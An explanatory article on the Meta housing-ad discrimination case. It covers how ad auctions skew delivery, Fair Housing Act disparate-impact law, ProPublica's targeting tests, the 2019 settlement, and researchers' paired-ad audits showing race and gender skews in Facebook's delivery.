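# Correcting discrimination that emerges in optimized ad delivery: the Meta housing case

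## How an ad auction decides who sees a housing ad, and what the law forbids

The Meta housing case is an American civil rights dispute about who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. It began in 2016, when journalists showed that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by ethnicity. Researchers later found that Facebook's own software showed housing and job ads to audiences skewed by race and gender, even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta Platforms, which owns both services, and the two sides settled the same month. Meta then built the Variance Reduction System, software that measures the audience of each running housing ad and adjusts the ad's bids to bring that audience closer to the one the advertiser chose. Court supervision of the settlement was due to end in June 2026.

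The U.S. Department of Justice, in *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), said Facebook had more than 223 million monthly users in the United States and advertising revenue of about $114.9 billion for 2021. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the remedy a first-of-its-kind change to the company's delivery system. To judge whether it worked, a reader needs to know how Meta picks an ad for a given person and how American housing law applies to that choice.

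### From the advertiser's order to the user's screen

An advertiser with an apartment to fill gives Meta an ad (a picture, some text, a link), a budget, a goal and a description of the audience, which can be as broad as every adult in a city. The advertiser's choice of who may see the ad is called *ad targeting*. The platform then chooses which people in that audience actually see it, a step called *ad delivery*. A budget of $20 a day can't show the ad to a whole city, so delivery always leaves people out.

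Who sees an ad depends a good deal on the advertiser's goal, which can be as many showings as possible, clicks, or sales, among other things. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, the company uses the goal to decide who gets the ad, so if the advertiser wants app installs, Meta delivers it to people who are more likely to install the app. A landlord who asks for clicks is therefore asking Meta to find people who click, and they may not be the people looking hardest for a home.

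The advertiser sets a budget, and Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, raising the bid as needed to get results at the lowest cost. Meta's *Bid Strategy* lists optional controls, such as a ceiling on any single bid. Imana and colleagues point out that the advertiser never learns what Meta bid for a particular user or what that user cost.

Each chance to show an ad sets off its own auction. When someone scrolling through Facebook nears a spot for an ad, Meta's system gathers the ads whose audience includes that person, passes them through several ranking stages, and runs an automatic auction among them. The highest bid does not necessarily win. The ad with the highest *total value* does:

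**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The *estimated action rate* is the platform's learned prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Instagram tells its users that the prediction may draw on their activity on and off Meta's services, and that the models improve as more people see an ad and respond to it. The quality score reflects feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and signs of low quality, such as sensational wording.

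A bid is measured in dollars per click and the estimated action rate in clicks per showing, so their product is the dollar value to the advertiser of showing this ad to this person now. Meta's engineers sometimes write the rule more compactly. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines total bid as advertiser bid plus quality bid, where "advertiser bid" already means the money value of one showing. In both versions, Meta's machine learning controls every term, and the advertiser sees none of them.

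Three more words recur throughout the case. An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one user. *Reach* is the number of different people who see the ad at least once. A thousand impressions can mean a thousand people, or 250 people who each saw the ad four times, so a group's impressions can rise while its reach stands still. *Skew* is a difference between the demographic make-up of the people who saw the ad and that of a stated comparison group. The usual comparison in this case is with the *eligible audience*, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The *actual audience* is the part of it that saw the ad in question. (The 2022 settlement puts a number on the gap between the two and calls it variance.)

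### How a small difference becomes a complete one

Suppose a landlord targets an audience split evenly between two groups, A and B, and bids $1 per click for both. Meta's model predicts that group A will click on 2.0% of showings and group B on 1.5%. The only competing ad is for running shoes and is worth $17 per thousand showings, no matter who sees it. This example leaves out quality scores for now.

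| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Expected clicks per 1,000 impressions | 20 | 15 |
| Value of the housing ad per 1,000 impressions, at $1 per click | $20 | $15 |
| Value of the rival ad per 1,000 impressions | $17 | $17 |
| Winner | Housing ad, every time | Rival ad, every time |

The landlord chose an audience split evenly between groups A and B, but the ad was shown only to group A, even though group B's predicted click rate was three quarters of group A's.

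Nobody chose this outcome. The landlord wanted both groups and offered the same price for each, and the shoe seller valued everyone alike. Meta applied one formula to every user, and its predictions may have been accurate. Meta could have made them without any record of who belongs to which group, since clicking habits can differ between groups for many reasons. The difference between the groups grew because each slot has one winner. The housing ad wins if it comes out above $17, which here means a predicted click rate above 1.7%, and loses if it comes out below, regardless of the margin.

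Automatic bidding might not fix this result. Suppose the landlord has to pay $17 per thousand impressions to match the shoe ad. A click then costs 85 cents in group A and about $1.13 in group B. Software that optimizes for the cheapest clicks will spend on group A first, and the budget may run out before any of it is spent on group B.

Real delivery is noisier than this, and much of the noise narrows the gap between the groups. Predictions vary from person to person, so some members of group B would score above 1.7% and see the ad, while some members of group A would score below it and not see it. Competing ads also change from one auction to the next. If the best competing ad's value were equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $25, the landlord would win two thirds of the A slots and one third of the B slots, a ratio of two to one, even though the ratio of the predictions was only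 four to three. If that value were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $25, the landlord would win 80% and 60%, and the ratio would be four to three, the same as in the predictions. The auction magnifies a difference most when the values of competing ads are close to the housing ad's own.

Quality scores can help or hurt the housing ad. A score worth an extra $3 per thousand impressions would raise the ad's total value to $23 and $18, enough to win in both groups and eliminate the skew. If a rival had a $4 quality-score advantage, the housing ad would lose in both.

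Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination through optimization* that platforms also try not to show one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and may spread a budget over the life of a campaign. Exactly how they do this is poorly documented. The researchers also describe how delivery can be skewed without any difference in predictions. Some users are worth more to advertisers in general, and an ad with a low budget will tend to lose the auctions for them. If the apartment ad had been worth $17 per thousand impressions in both groups, and rivals had offered $15 for A and $20 for B, the landlord would again have reached only group A.

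In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta acknowledges that competition, or differences in people's interests and activity, could affect who gets an ad even when the targeting options and model inputs look neutral. It gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in physics. A model that learns from their clicks may predict their behavior correctly and still perpetuate an existing inequality.

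### What the Fair Housing Act prohibits

This raises a legal question for housing ads, though not for ads for most products. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 originally covered race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, then disability and familial status in 1988. Familial status mostly concerns households with children under 18, but it also covers pregnancy. The Act doesn't cover age or income, so an ad that only older or richer people see falls outside it unless the pattern also tracks a listed trait.

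Two of the Fair Housing Act's prohibitions matter most here, and both appear in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. The first makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a dwelling, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it, because of a protected trait. The second makes it unlawful to make, print or publish a notice or advertisement for a dwelling that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on a protected trait, or to cause someone else to do so.

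The advertising rule clearly covers a notice that reads "no children". It applies less clearly to an ad whose text welcomes everybody but whose delivery favors some groups. A regulation from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the agency that investigates complaints under the Act, addresses this problem more directly. It bars advertisers from choosing media or locations that deny part of the market information about housing because of a protected trait. An older example would be a landlord who advertises only in a newspaper that white people read. On Facebook, software makes the equivalent choice separately for each user.

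### Intent and effect

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord tells Facebook to hide an ad from mothers. The plaintiff must prove a discriminatory intent or motive. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, and the plaintiff need not prove a motive. For example, after Hurricane Katrina, St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana restricted housing rentals to the owner's blood relatives. The ordinance did not mention race, but the area was 88.3% white and 7.6% Black, and a federal court struck the ordinance down.

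In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, a question it had not settled before. A Dallas nonprofit had sued the Texas agency that distributes federal tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that the agency approved too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. It cited evidence that 92.29% of the tax-credit units in Dallas were in census tracts where fewer than half the residents were white. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action rather than the intent behind it. He added that when Congress amended the Act in 1988, it knew that nine federal appeals courts already read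 it this way. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the Court had been wrong to drop the intent requirement in earlier employment cases and should not repeat the mistake in housing law.

A HUD rule from 2013 sets out how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff first proves that a particular practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. (In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact rules and leave the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations* (2026).)

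The majority let plaintiffs use the theory but limited it heavily. Besides showing a statistical gap, a plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". The Court also read the Act to forbid only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Kennedy worried that looser standards would push landlords and agencies toward racial quotas. Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the causation test forces plaintiffs to draw a direct link between a policy and a disparity, and has led courts to assess segregation without regard to its history.

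### Why an unintended skew fits neither category neatly

Suppose that groups A and B in the landlord example are white and Black users. A disparate-treatment claim is hard to make because neither party had a discriminatory motive. The landlord asked to reach both groups, and Meta wanted clicks. A plaintiff could argue that a company has decided to treat people differently if it gives its model data about race, or close substitutes for race, knowing what the model will do with them. The Justice Department pleaded a version of that argument in 2022, along with a disparate-impact claim. The argument weakens as a company removes such data, and the skew in the worked example occurs without any.

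Disparate impact seems to fit better, since it was made for neutral rules with unequal results. Ranking ads by predicted response is a policy applied in every auction, unlike a one-time decision to build in a particular place, which the Supreme Court thought might not count as a policy at all. Causation is harder to show, because the predictions summarize users' own behavior and rival advertisers supply the $17 that turns a modest gap into a total one. Meta could argue that it is being held responsible for disparities it did not create, which the Court's causation test is meant to prevent. But Meta wrote the formula and controls every term in it, and users' habits and rivals' budgets would not produce such an audience under a different ranking rule. In the example, the argument against Meta seems stronger, but real skews have mixed causes that an outsider cannot easily separate.

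If a plaintiff cleared that hurdle, Meta would argue that ranking by relevance serves legitimate interests because people see ads they care about and advertisers waste less money. The case would then depend on whether another way of delivering ads could serve those interests with less skew. This is partly an engineering question, which courts have little practice answering.

Group B can still rent the apartment, but its members don't know it exists, and whether withholding an ad makes a dwelling "unavailable" is open to argument. Missing one ad is a slight loss. Any damage builds up over thousands of ads that steer the same people away from the same neighborhoods. Those people would also find it hard to complain, because they don't know which ads they weren't shown.

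Platforms have had another possible defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, such as a landlord's ad. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform may find it harder to claim to be a neutral publisher when it shapes who sees the ad, though they leave the legal analysis to lawyers.

Even if a plaintiff won, choosing a remedy would be difficult. In 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to focus on removing the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral means, and it warned that racial targets or quotas in a remedial order might raise constitutional questions. But a company cannot tell whether it has reduced a racial skew in ad delivery without estimating the race of the people who saw the ad and comparing the result with some figure for what the audience's racial makeup should have been.

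## 2016 to 2019: taking demographic options away from advertisers

The first complaints about housing ads on Facebook were about ad targeting. Facebook gave advertisers long lists of groups, some of them ethnic, that they could include in or exclude from an ad's audience.

In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters. They set it to exclude users Facebook had labeled as having an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity." Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes after they ordered it, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The reporters later clarified that they had placed the ad in Facebook's housing categories. The ad did not offer a home, however, so the test did not show whether Facebook would have stopped the same exclusions on an ad for an apartment.

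Facebook replied that "ethnic affinity" was not the same as race. Steve Satterfield, a policy manager at the company, said Facebook did not ask members their race and assigned the label based on the pages and posts they had liked. He added that advertisers had ordinary reasons to exclude a group, such as comparing an English campaign that left out the Hispanic group with a campaign in Spanish. That is a fair point about advertising in general, but it does little to justify offering the option for apartment ads. A landlord who wants to avoid Black tenants only needs a label that is usually right, and Facebook itself listed ethnic affinity under "Demographics".

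ProPublica compared Facebook with the *New York Times*, which agreed to screen its housing ads after losing a Fair Housing Act case. The newspaper's software rejected phrases such as "whites only" and flagged possible code words, such as "near churches", for a person to check. This screening would not have caught the problem on Facebook, where an advertiser could write an ad that welcomed everyone and still use the settings to hide it from Black users.

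### Two promises and a second test

In November 2016, Egan (2016) announced in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* that Facebook would build tools to disable ethnic affinity targeting for housing, employment and credit ads. Three months later, the company said it had taken the promised steps. Facebook's *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2017) set out two rules. Facebook would reject any housing, employment or credit ad that used the ethnic segments, now called "multicultural affinity", to include or exclude people. Advertisers in those fields who used any other audience segment would have to certify that they were obeying anti-discrimination law. Both rules worked only if Facebook could recognize a housing ad, and it had just begun testing machine learning to do so.

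In November 2017 ProPublica tried again, this time with dozens of ads for fictional rental homes. The reporters excluded African Americans, mothers of high school children, people interested in wheelchair ramps, Jews, Spanish speakers and others. Facebook approved every ad, all but one within three minutes. The exception, which excluded people interested in Islam, took 22 minutes. The reporters never saw the certification screen.

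ProPublica also tested whether advertisers could use geography to exclude people by race. It limited one ad to Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white people, and Facebook's software displayed the message "Your audience selection is great!" Ami Vora, a Facebook vice president, said that a technical failure had kept the ads from triggering the extra checks, and that the system had flagged millions of other ads.

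On December 1, 2017, Facebook took the simpler step of removing the option to exclude multicultural affinity groups, as it told developers in *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017). This meant it no longer had to recognize a housing ad in order to block a racial exclusion.

### The fair housing groups sue

The National Fair Housing Alliance and local groups from New York, Miami and San Antonio sued Facebook in a New York federal court in March 2018. Using ProPublica's method, they had invented housing companies and bought ads in the companies' names. ProPublica (2018) reported that Facebook now blocked exclusions by race, but the groups could still hide ads from "soccer moms", parents of teenagers, and users interested in disabled parking permits or Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. None of these labels names a trait in the Fair Housing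 Act, but they track sex, family status, disability and national origin, which the Act protects.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *First Amended Complaint* (2018), the groups argued that Facebook had helped create the discriminatory ads by collecting data on its users, sorting them into categories and giving advertisers a list of people to exclude. They were trying to counter the Section 230 defense, which covers only content that others supply. Facebook had used that defense in a separate California case, saying that advertisers were responsible for both the content of their ads and the choice of audience. The New York case settled without a judgment on who was right.

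The groups also pointed out that a family could see a "for rent" sign or a newspaper ad even if the landlord hoped they wouldn't, but would never know that a Facebook ad existed if it excluded them.

ProPublica and the fair housing groups had both shown that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to discriminate, so the natural remedy was to remove those tools. Some computer scientists already doubted that this would be enough. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) showed that a malicious advertiser could build a highly discriminatory audience on Facebook without using any sensitive attribute. The paper argued that rules against discrimination should be based on who ends up in the audience, regardless of the attributes used to select it.

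### What Facebook agreed to in March 2019

In March 2019, Facebook settled with the fair housing groups and with the plaintiffs in four other cases about housing, employment and credit ads. Under National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), the company paid the housing groups $1.95 million, gave them $500,000 in advertising credit and admitted no wrongdoing. Its rules covered only housing ads, but ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by Facebook and the plaintiffs, extends them to employment and credit ads.

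Advertisers in all three fields would have to use a separate portal with fewer options:

| Targeting tool | New rule for housing, employment and credit ads |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | No targeting |
| Location | No ZIP codes, and a radius of at least 15 miles around any city center, address or map pin |
| Demographics, interests and behaviors | No options that describe a protected group or appear to relate to one; advertisers may use the remaining options only to include people |
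| Lookalike Audiences | A new version that ignores age, gender and several other profile fields |

A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, more than twice the land area of New York City, so nobody could repeat the Brooklyn test through the portal. The two sides could change the radius for housing ads if evidence showed that it was irrelevant or ineffective against racial segregation.

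The rule on interests was less exact. It barred options whose *names* described a protected group or seemed to be associated with one. This clearly ruled out "soccer moms", but an interest with a neutral name could be allowed even if nearly everyone who held it was white. The housing groups could at least object before Facebook added an option to the portal. Speicher and colleagues' proposal would have required Facebook to check who held each interest.

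Facebook also agreed to build a page where anyone could search current housing ads, and to let the housing groups place test ads for three years. It promised to meet with the groups every six months and to study how the new version of Lookalike Audiences affected the delivery of ads by gender. If the study found a problem, Facebook had to discuss it and consider feasible reforms, but it did not have to adopt any. A week after Facebook announced the settlement, HUD brought its own discrimination charge against the company.

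### From Lookalike Audiences to Special Ad Audiences

*Lookalike Audiences* lets an advertiser supply examples of the people it wants to reach instead of describing them, as most targeting options require. A property company might upload the names and email addresses of its current tenants. Facebook finds the tenants' user accounts, which become the *source audience*, and an algorithm searches for other users who share "common qualities" with them. The smallest audience it produces is 1% of the target country's population, which in the United States meant about 2.3 million people.

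If a building's tenants are mostly white, people who resemble them may be mostly white too. The landlord's new ad would then go mostly to white people, even if the landlord didn't intend or notice it.

For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook introduced a replacement, *Special Ad Audiences*, that worked the same way for advertisers but used fewer inputs. The algorithm could no longer use a person's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code, answer to the profile question "interested in" or activity in Facebook Groups. It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and most behavior, including the pages people liked, the apps they used, the ads they responded to and their visits to outside websites that carried Facebook's tracking code.

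### Testing the two tools side by side

Facebook kept the original tool for other kinds of ads, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the algorithm with a version that lacked the demographic inputs. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* between October and December 2019, after the portal's September 30 deadline.

The team used public voter records from New York and North Carolina to build source audiences with known demographics, such as one of only women. They gave each source audience to both tools, ran the same ad to the two resulting audiences, and checked Facebook's report of who had seen it. They used a plain ad for Google's search engine because Facebook's software would have recognized a real housing ad and blocked the Lookalike version, and because they wanted to keep the ad's content from affecting the comparison.

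| Everyone in the source audience was... | Share of the same group among people who saw the ad: Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Aged 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Aged 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Assuming an unbiased tool would have reached women and men equally, removing gender and the other fields reduced the gender skew by about 5 of its 46 percentage points. It changed the age skew almost not at all for the youngest adults and reduced it more for older groups, although people over 65 still made up nearly half of the audience built from a list of people over 65.

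These figures describe the people who saw the ad, so they reflect both the audience tool and ad delivery. When the source list was 80% people over 65 and 20% people aged 18 to 24, the younger group made up 70% of those who saw the Lookalike ad and 65% of those who saw the Special Ad version. Something besides resemblance to the source list clearly affected who saw the ads. But both ads had the same content and went through the same delivery system, so the comparison between the tools is more reliable than either figure alone.

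Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. The team made source lists of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, plus much larger reference lists of other voters of each race. They then used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In one example, excluding the white reference list from an audience cut its estimated reach by 37,000, from 397,000 to 360,000. Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on that list, which implied that about 46% of those people were in the audience.

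By this method, the Special Ad audience grown from Black voters contained 62.3% of the Black reference list and 12.3% of the white one. The Lookalike audience contained 61.0% and 16.0%, so in this comparison the gap was slightly wider without the demographic inputs. Across 20 source lists of each race, the skew was slightly smaller in Special Ad audiences than in Lookalike audiences, but it remained. Most people in these audiences were on neither reference list. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial results suggestive rather than conclusive, but the evidence on gender and age is much stronger.

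The researchers also tested Special Ad audiences as an employer might, starting from a list of Facebook's own employees. To build the list, they generated every combination of two to five letters followed by "@fb.com". This produced more than 12 million addresses, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they built a second list of the same size from random American phone numbers. They then ran the same job ad to a Special Ad audience made from each list. Men made up 88% of those who saw the ad in the employee-based audience and 54% in the audience based on random numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15%, respectively.

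### Why deleting a trait does not delete its effects

The problem arises because a person's other data carries much of the same information as the missing field. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly.

Suppose there are as many women as men, and 60% of women and 40% of men like a certain page. Guessing a user's gender from that page alone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such pages, choosing the gender that most of them suggest would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 pages, about 98%. These figures assume that the pages are independent clues. In practice, people's habits overlap, so each new page adds less. But Facebook had far more than 101 clues about most people. In 2016 ProPublica counted nearly 50,000 categories that the company placed users in.

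The algorithm doesn't need to infer anyone's gender for this to happen. Given a list of women, it looks for what they have in common. Even without the gender field, they have in common the pages, apps and ads that women use more than men do, and most other users who match that pattern are women. The permitted fields could have the same effect. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, told ProPublica that a list of software engineers might serve as a proxy for men.

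Facebook did not ask users for their race, and the settlement's list of forbidden profile fields does not include it. Of the fields on that list, ZIP code was probably the most informative about race, because American neighborhoods are so segregated, but many other clues to race remained.

It's hard to see where Facebook could have stopped deleting inputs, because almost any habit is somewhat more common in one group than another, and the same habits make the tool useful to advertisers. In August 2019 HUD proposed a rule that had the same problem. It would have let a company accused of disparate impact defend its algorithm by showing that the inputs did not materially rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected traits and that the model predicted something legitimate. But the pages in the example above nearly reveal gender when combined, even though no single page is a close proxy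 for it. Sapiezynski and colleagues called HUD's approach flawed, and their results support that criticism.

### What the restrictions did achieve

The settlement ended the easiest kind of discrimination, in which advertisers deliberately chose who would see an ad. An advertiser using the new portal could not exclude an ethnic group, target white ZIP codes or hide an apartment ad from mothers. Galen Sherwin of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented some of the plaintiffs, said they had known that these changes would not solve the wider problem of targeting based on users' data.

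The searchable page of housing ads also helped with the complaint that people could not know which ads they were missing. Facebook has published its active housing ads since December 2019, according to the Department of Justice. Renters can now look for ads that Facebook never showed them, though few people are likely to search an ad archive for a home.

Enforcement was weak at first. In November 2019 ProPublica bought dozens of housing and employment ads without declaring them as such, and Facebook's software approved most of them with the old targeting options, even when the text said "Rent this home". One housing ad reached only married people aged 25 to 45 who were interested in parenting. Facebook said it had tightened its checks on December 4 and would have caught the ads after that date, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*.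 Meta kept Special Ad Audiences until 2022, when it agreed to withdraw them under its settlement with the Justice Department.

The restrictions also hindered advertisers who wanted a more balanced audience. A Chicago-area construction union advertised its apprenticeships with videos and photos of female members, yet about two thirds of the people who saw the ads were men. The union had targeted people interested in construction, which may explain part of the gap. Before the settlement, it could have bought extra ads aimed at women, but the portal no longer offered that option.

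An ad targeted at a balanced audience could still be shown mostly to women or mostly to men. Sapiezynski and colleagues showed two job ads to the Special Ad audience they had built from random Americans. Women made up 72% of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence. Both ads used the same targeting, so the difference must have arisen in ad delivery. The 2019 settlement required Facebook to do little more about delivery than study the problem.

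## 2019: experiments showing that delivery itself skews by race and gender

HUD's March 2019 charge went further than the lawsuits Facebook had just settled. HUD said Facebook's ad system discriminated among users even when advertisers had not chosen to. Facebook answered that the agency had "no evidence" of this. A company spokesperson also told ProPublica that Facebook had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data on who was seeing ads.

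Six days later, Ali and colleagues, researchers from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the advocacy group Upturn, published evidence they had gathered without Facebook's help. They had bought hundreds of ads as ordinary customers, spending more than $8,500, and recorded who saw them. Most of the ads were meant to get clicks on a link, had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours.

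The tests on gender needed audiences that were not already skewed, so the team generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Using separate lists also kept the team's own ads from bidding against each other for the same users. Every two minutes, the researchers collected Facebook's count of the men and women each ad had reached. They repeated some of the tests on all adult users in the United States and again found skews.

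### A bigger budget reached more women

Lambrecht and Tucker had earlier run an ad promoting careers in science and technology. It went mostly to men, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. The researchers suspected that women cost more to reach, so a cheap ad lost the auctions to be shown to them.

Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running several copies of one ad at each of six daily budgets: $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 among all U.S. users and −0.73 in the phone-number audiences, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

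The team attributes this result to the prices set by other advertisers' bids. However, the test does not fully separate the effect of those bids from the effect of Facebook's own predictions. A small budget buys the cheapest clicks first, and a click can be cheap because few other advertisers want to reach the user or because Facebook's model predicts that the user will click. The test does show that an advertiser can shift the gender balance of an audience by about ten percentage points without changing the ad or its targeting. The researchers did not run the same test for race.

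### Why the ads ran side by side

If budget alone can do this, a single ad's audience is weak evidence of how Facebook treats the ad's content. An ad that reaches 60% men may have run on an evening when more men were online, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. Ali and colleagues therefore ran different ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding settings, and compared the ads' viewers with each other rather than with an even split. This design is called a *paired-ad audit*.

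A simplified formula shows why it works:

**Men reached per woman = mix of users online × effect of rival bids × effect of the ad's content**

In a hypothetical audience, three men are online for every four women, a ratio of 0.75. Competing advertisers' bids make women harder to reach, which multiplies the ratio by 1.2. An ad whose content made no difference would therefore reach 0.9 men per woman, or 47% men. If one ad's content doubles that ratio and another's halves it, the ads will reach 1.8 and 0.45 men per woman, or 64% and 31% men. An outsider sees only these two percentages. But the audience and the competing bids affect both ads equally, so dividing one ad's ratio by the other's cancels their effects and leaves the fourfold difference due to content.

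The auditor doesn't need to know who was online or what rivals paid, and neither ad has to reach a balanced audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this paired design the only known way for an outsider to isolate the delivery algorithm's role. Auditors usually pick two ads that they expect to reach different audiences because of an existing imbalance, such as one for a job done mostly by men and one for a job done mostly by women. Imana and colleagues later adapted the design to test Meta's Variance Reduction System.

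### The picture mattered more than the words

The team's first pair was an ad about bodybuilding and an ad about cosmetics, both open to men and women. On average, more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women.

To find out which part of the ad caused the skew, the researchers stripped both ads down to a blank image and a link, then put the other parts back. In that form, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline or the text barely changed these figures. Adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew, and adding words to the picture then made no significant difference.

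Next they swapped the pictures, pairing the bodybuilding text with the cosmetics image and vice versa. The skew shrank but did not disappear. The ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split, so the words had some influence, at least when they conflicted with the image.

The skew was present from the start of each run, before many users could have responded to the ad. In another test, the team let the two original ads run for about six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. If Facebook had adjusted delivery only in response to clicks on these ads, the change should have come more slowly and followed a change in clicking.

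### Images that only software could see

These results suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures itself. The team tested this with images that people could not see.

The researchers chose five pictures they thought would appeal to men and five they thought would appeal to women. The news site The Intercept described a military scene and a martial arts fight in the first set and a rose in the second. The researchers then made a 98% transparent copy of each picture, using the transparency value that an image file can store for every pixel. On a white background the copies looked like blank squares, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves in Facebook's app and on its website. Software could still read the pixel data in the file.

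The researchers had to work around two of Facebook's systems. Its upload check rejected fully transparent images as duplicates, so the team made them 98% transparent. When the researchers chose clicks as an ad's objective, Facebook raised the image's contrast until the hidden picture was visible, so they chose reach instead.

The researchers ran 25 ads at the same time with the same words and link: ten with the visible pictures, ten with the transparent copies and five with plain white images. In the phone-number audiences, men made up about 43% of the people who saw the ads with masculine images and 39% of those who saw the ads with feminine images. Among all U.S. users, the figures were 58% and 44%. The researchers found no significant difference between the audiences of the visible pictures and those of the transparent copies.

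Because people could not see the pictures in the transparent ads, the difference in delivery between the two sets must have come from software that read the files. It arose even though the advertiser had not asked for clicks. Users' past behavior could still have mattered, since Facebook's software may have learned from millions of earlier ads that men click on pictures of fights, then applied that pattern to a new picture before anybody had responded to it. The researchers could not tell how the software classified images or how it used the result in the auction.

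The gap between masculine and feminine images was about 4 percentage points in the phone-number audiences and 14 among all U.S. users. The researchers had expected a larger gap in the larger audience, because Facebook would have more auctions to choose from. This result raises a concern about the targeting limits of March 2019. Ali and colleagues warn that such limits can push advertisers toward broader audiences, which let the delivery system decide more of who sees an ad.

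### Inferring race from location

Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used location as a proxy. North Carolina's public voter records include voters' self-reported race, and Facebook reports viewers' locations by media market, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations. They divided six markets into two sets and built audiences in which each race came from only one set.

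| | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–Spartanburg and Greenville–New Bern |
|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Audience B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| Audience C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

When an ad targeted audience A, the team could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. If the ad reached 600 people in Raleigh's set of markets and 400 in Charlotte's, the team estimated that 60% of viewers were white.

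People in Raleigh and Charlotte may differ in ways other than race. An ad might do well in Raleigh because of the local housing market, and the researchers would mistake a regional preference for a racial one. They used audience B to catch this error. If an ad appeals to 600 people in the first set of markets and 400 in the second, whatever their race, it will appear to reach 60% white users in audience A and 40% in audience B, and combining the two runs gives 50%. If Facebook instead steers the ad toward white users, so that they make up 60% of the people reached in each run, the combined figure will still be 60%.

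Audience C is larger but has no reversed version, so it does not control for regional differences. The team used it for the job ads and for an early trial of three ads for lists of the year's best albums. The ad for the general list reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for the country music list and 13% for the hip-hop list. The trial showed that the method could detect a large difference. The researchers concede that the result may also show Facebook's relevance predictions working as intended, since musical tastes differ.

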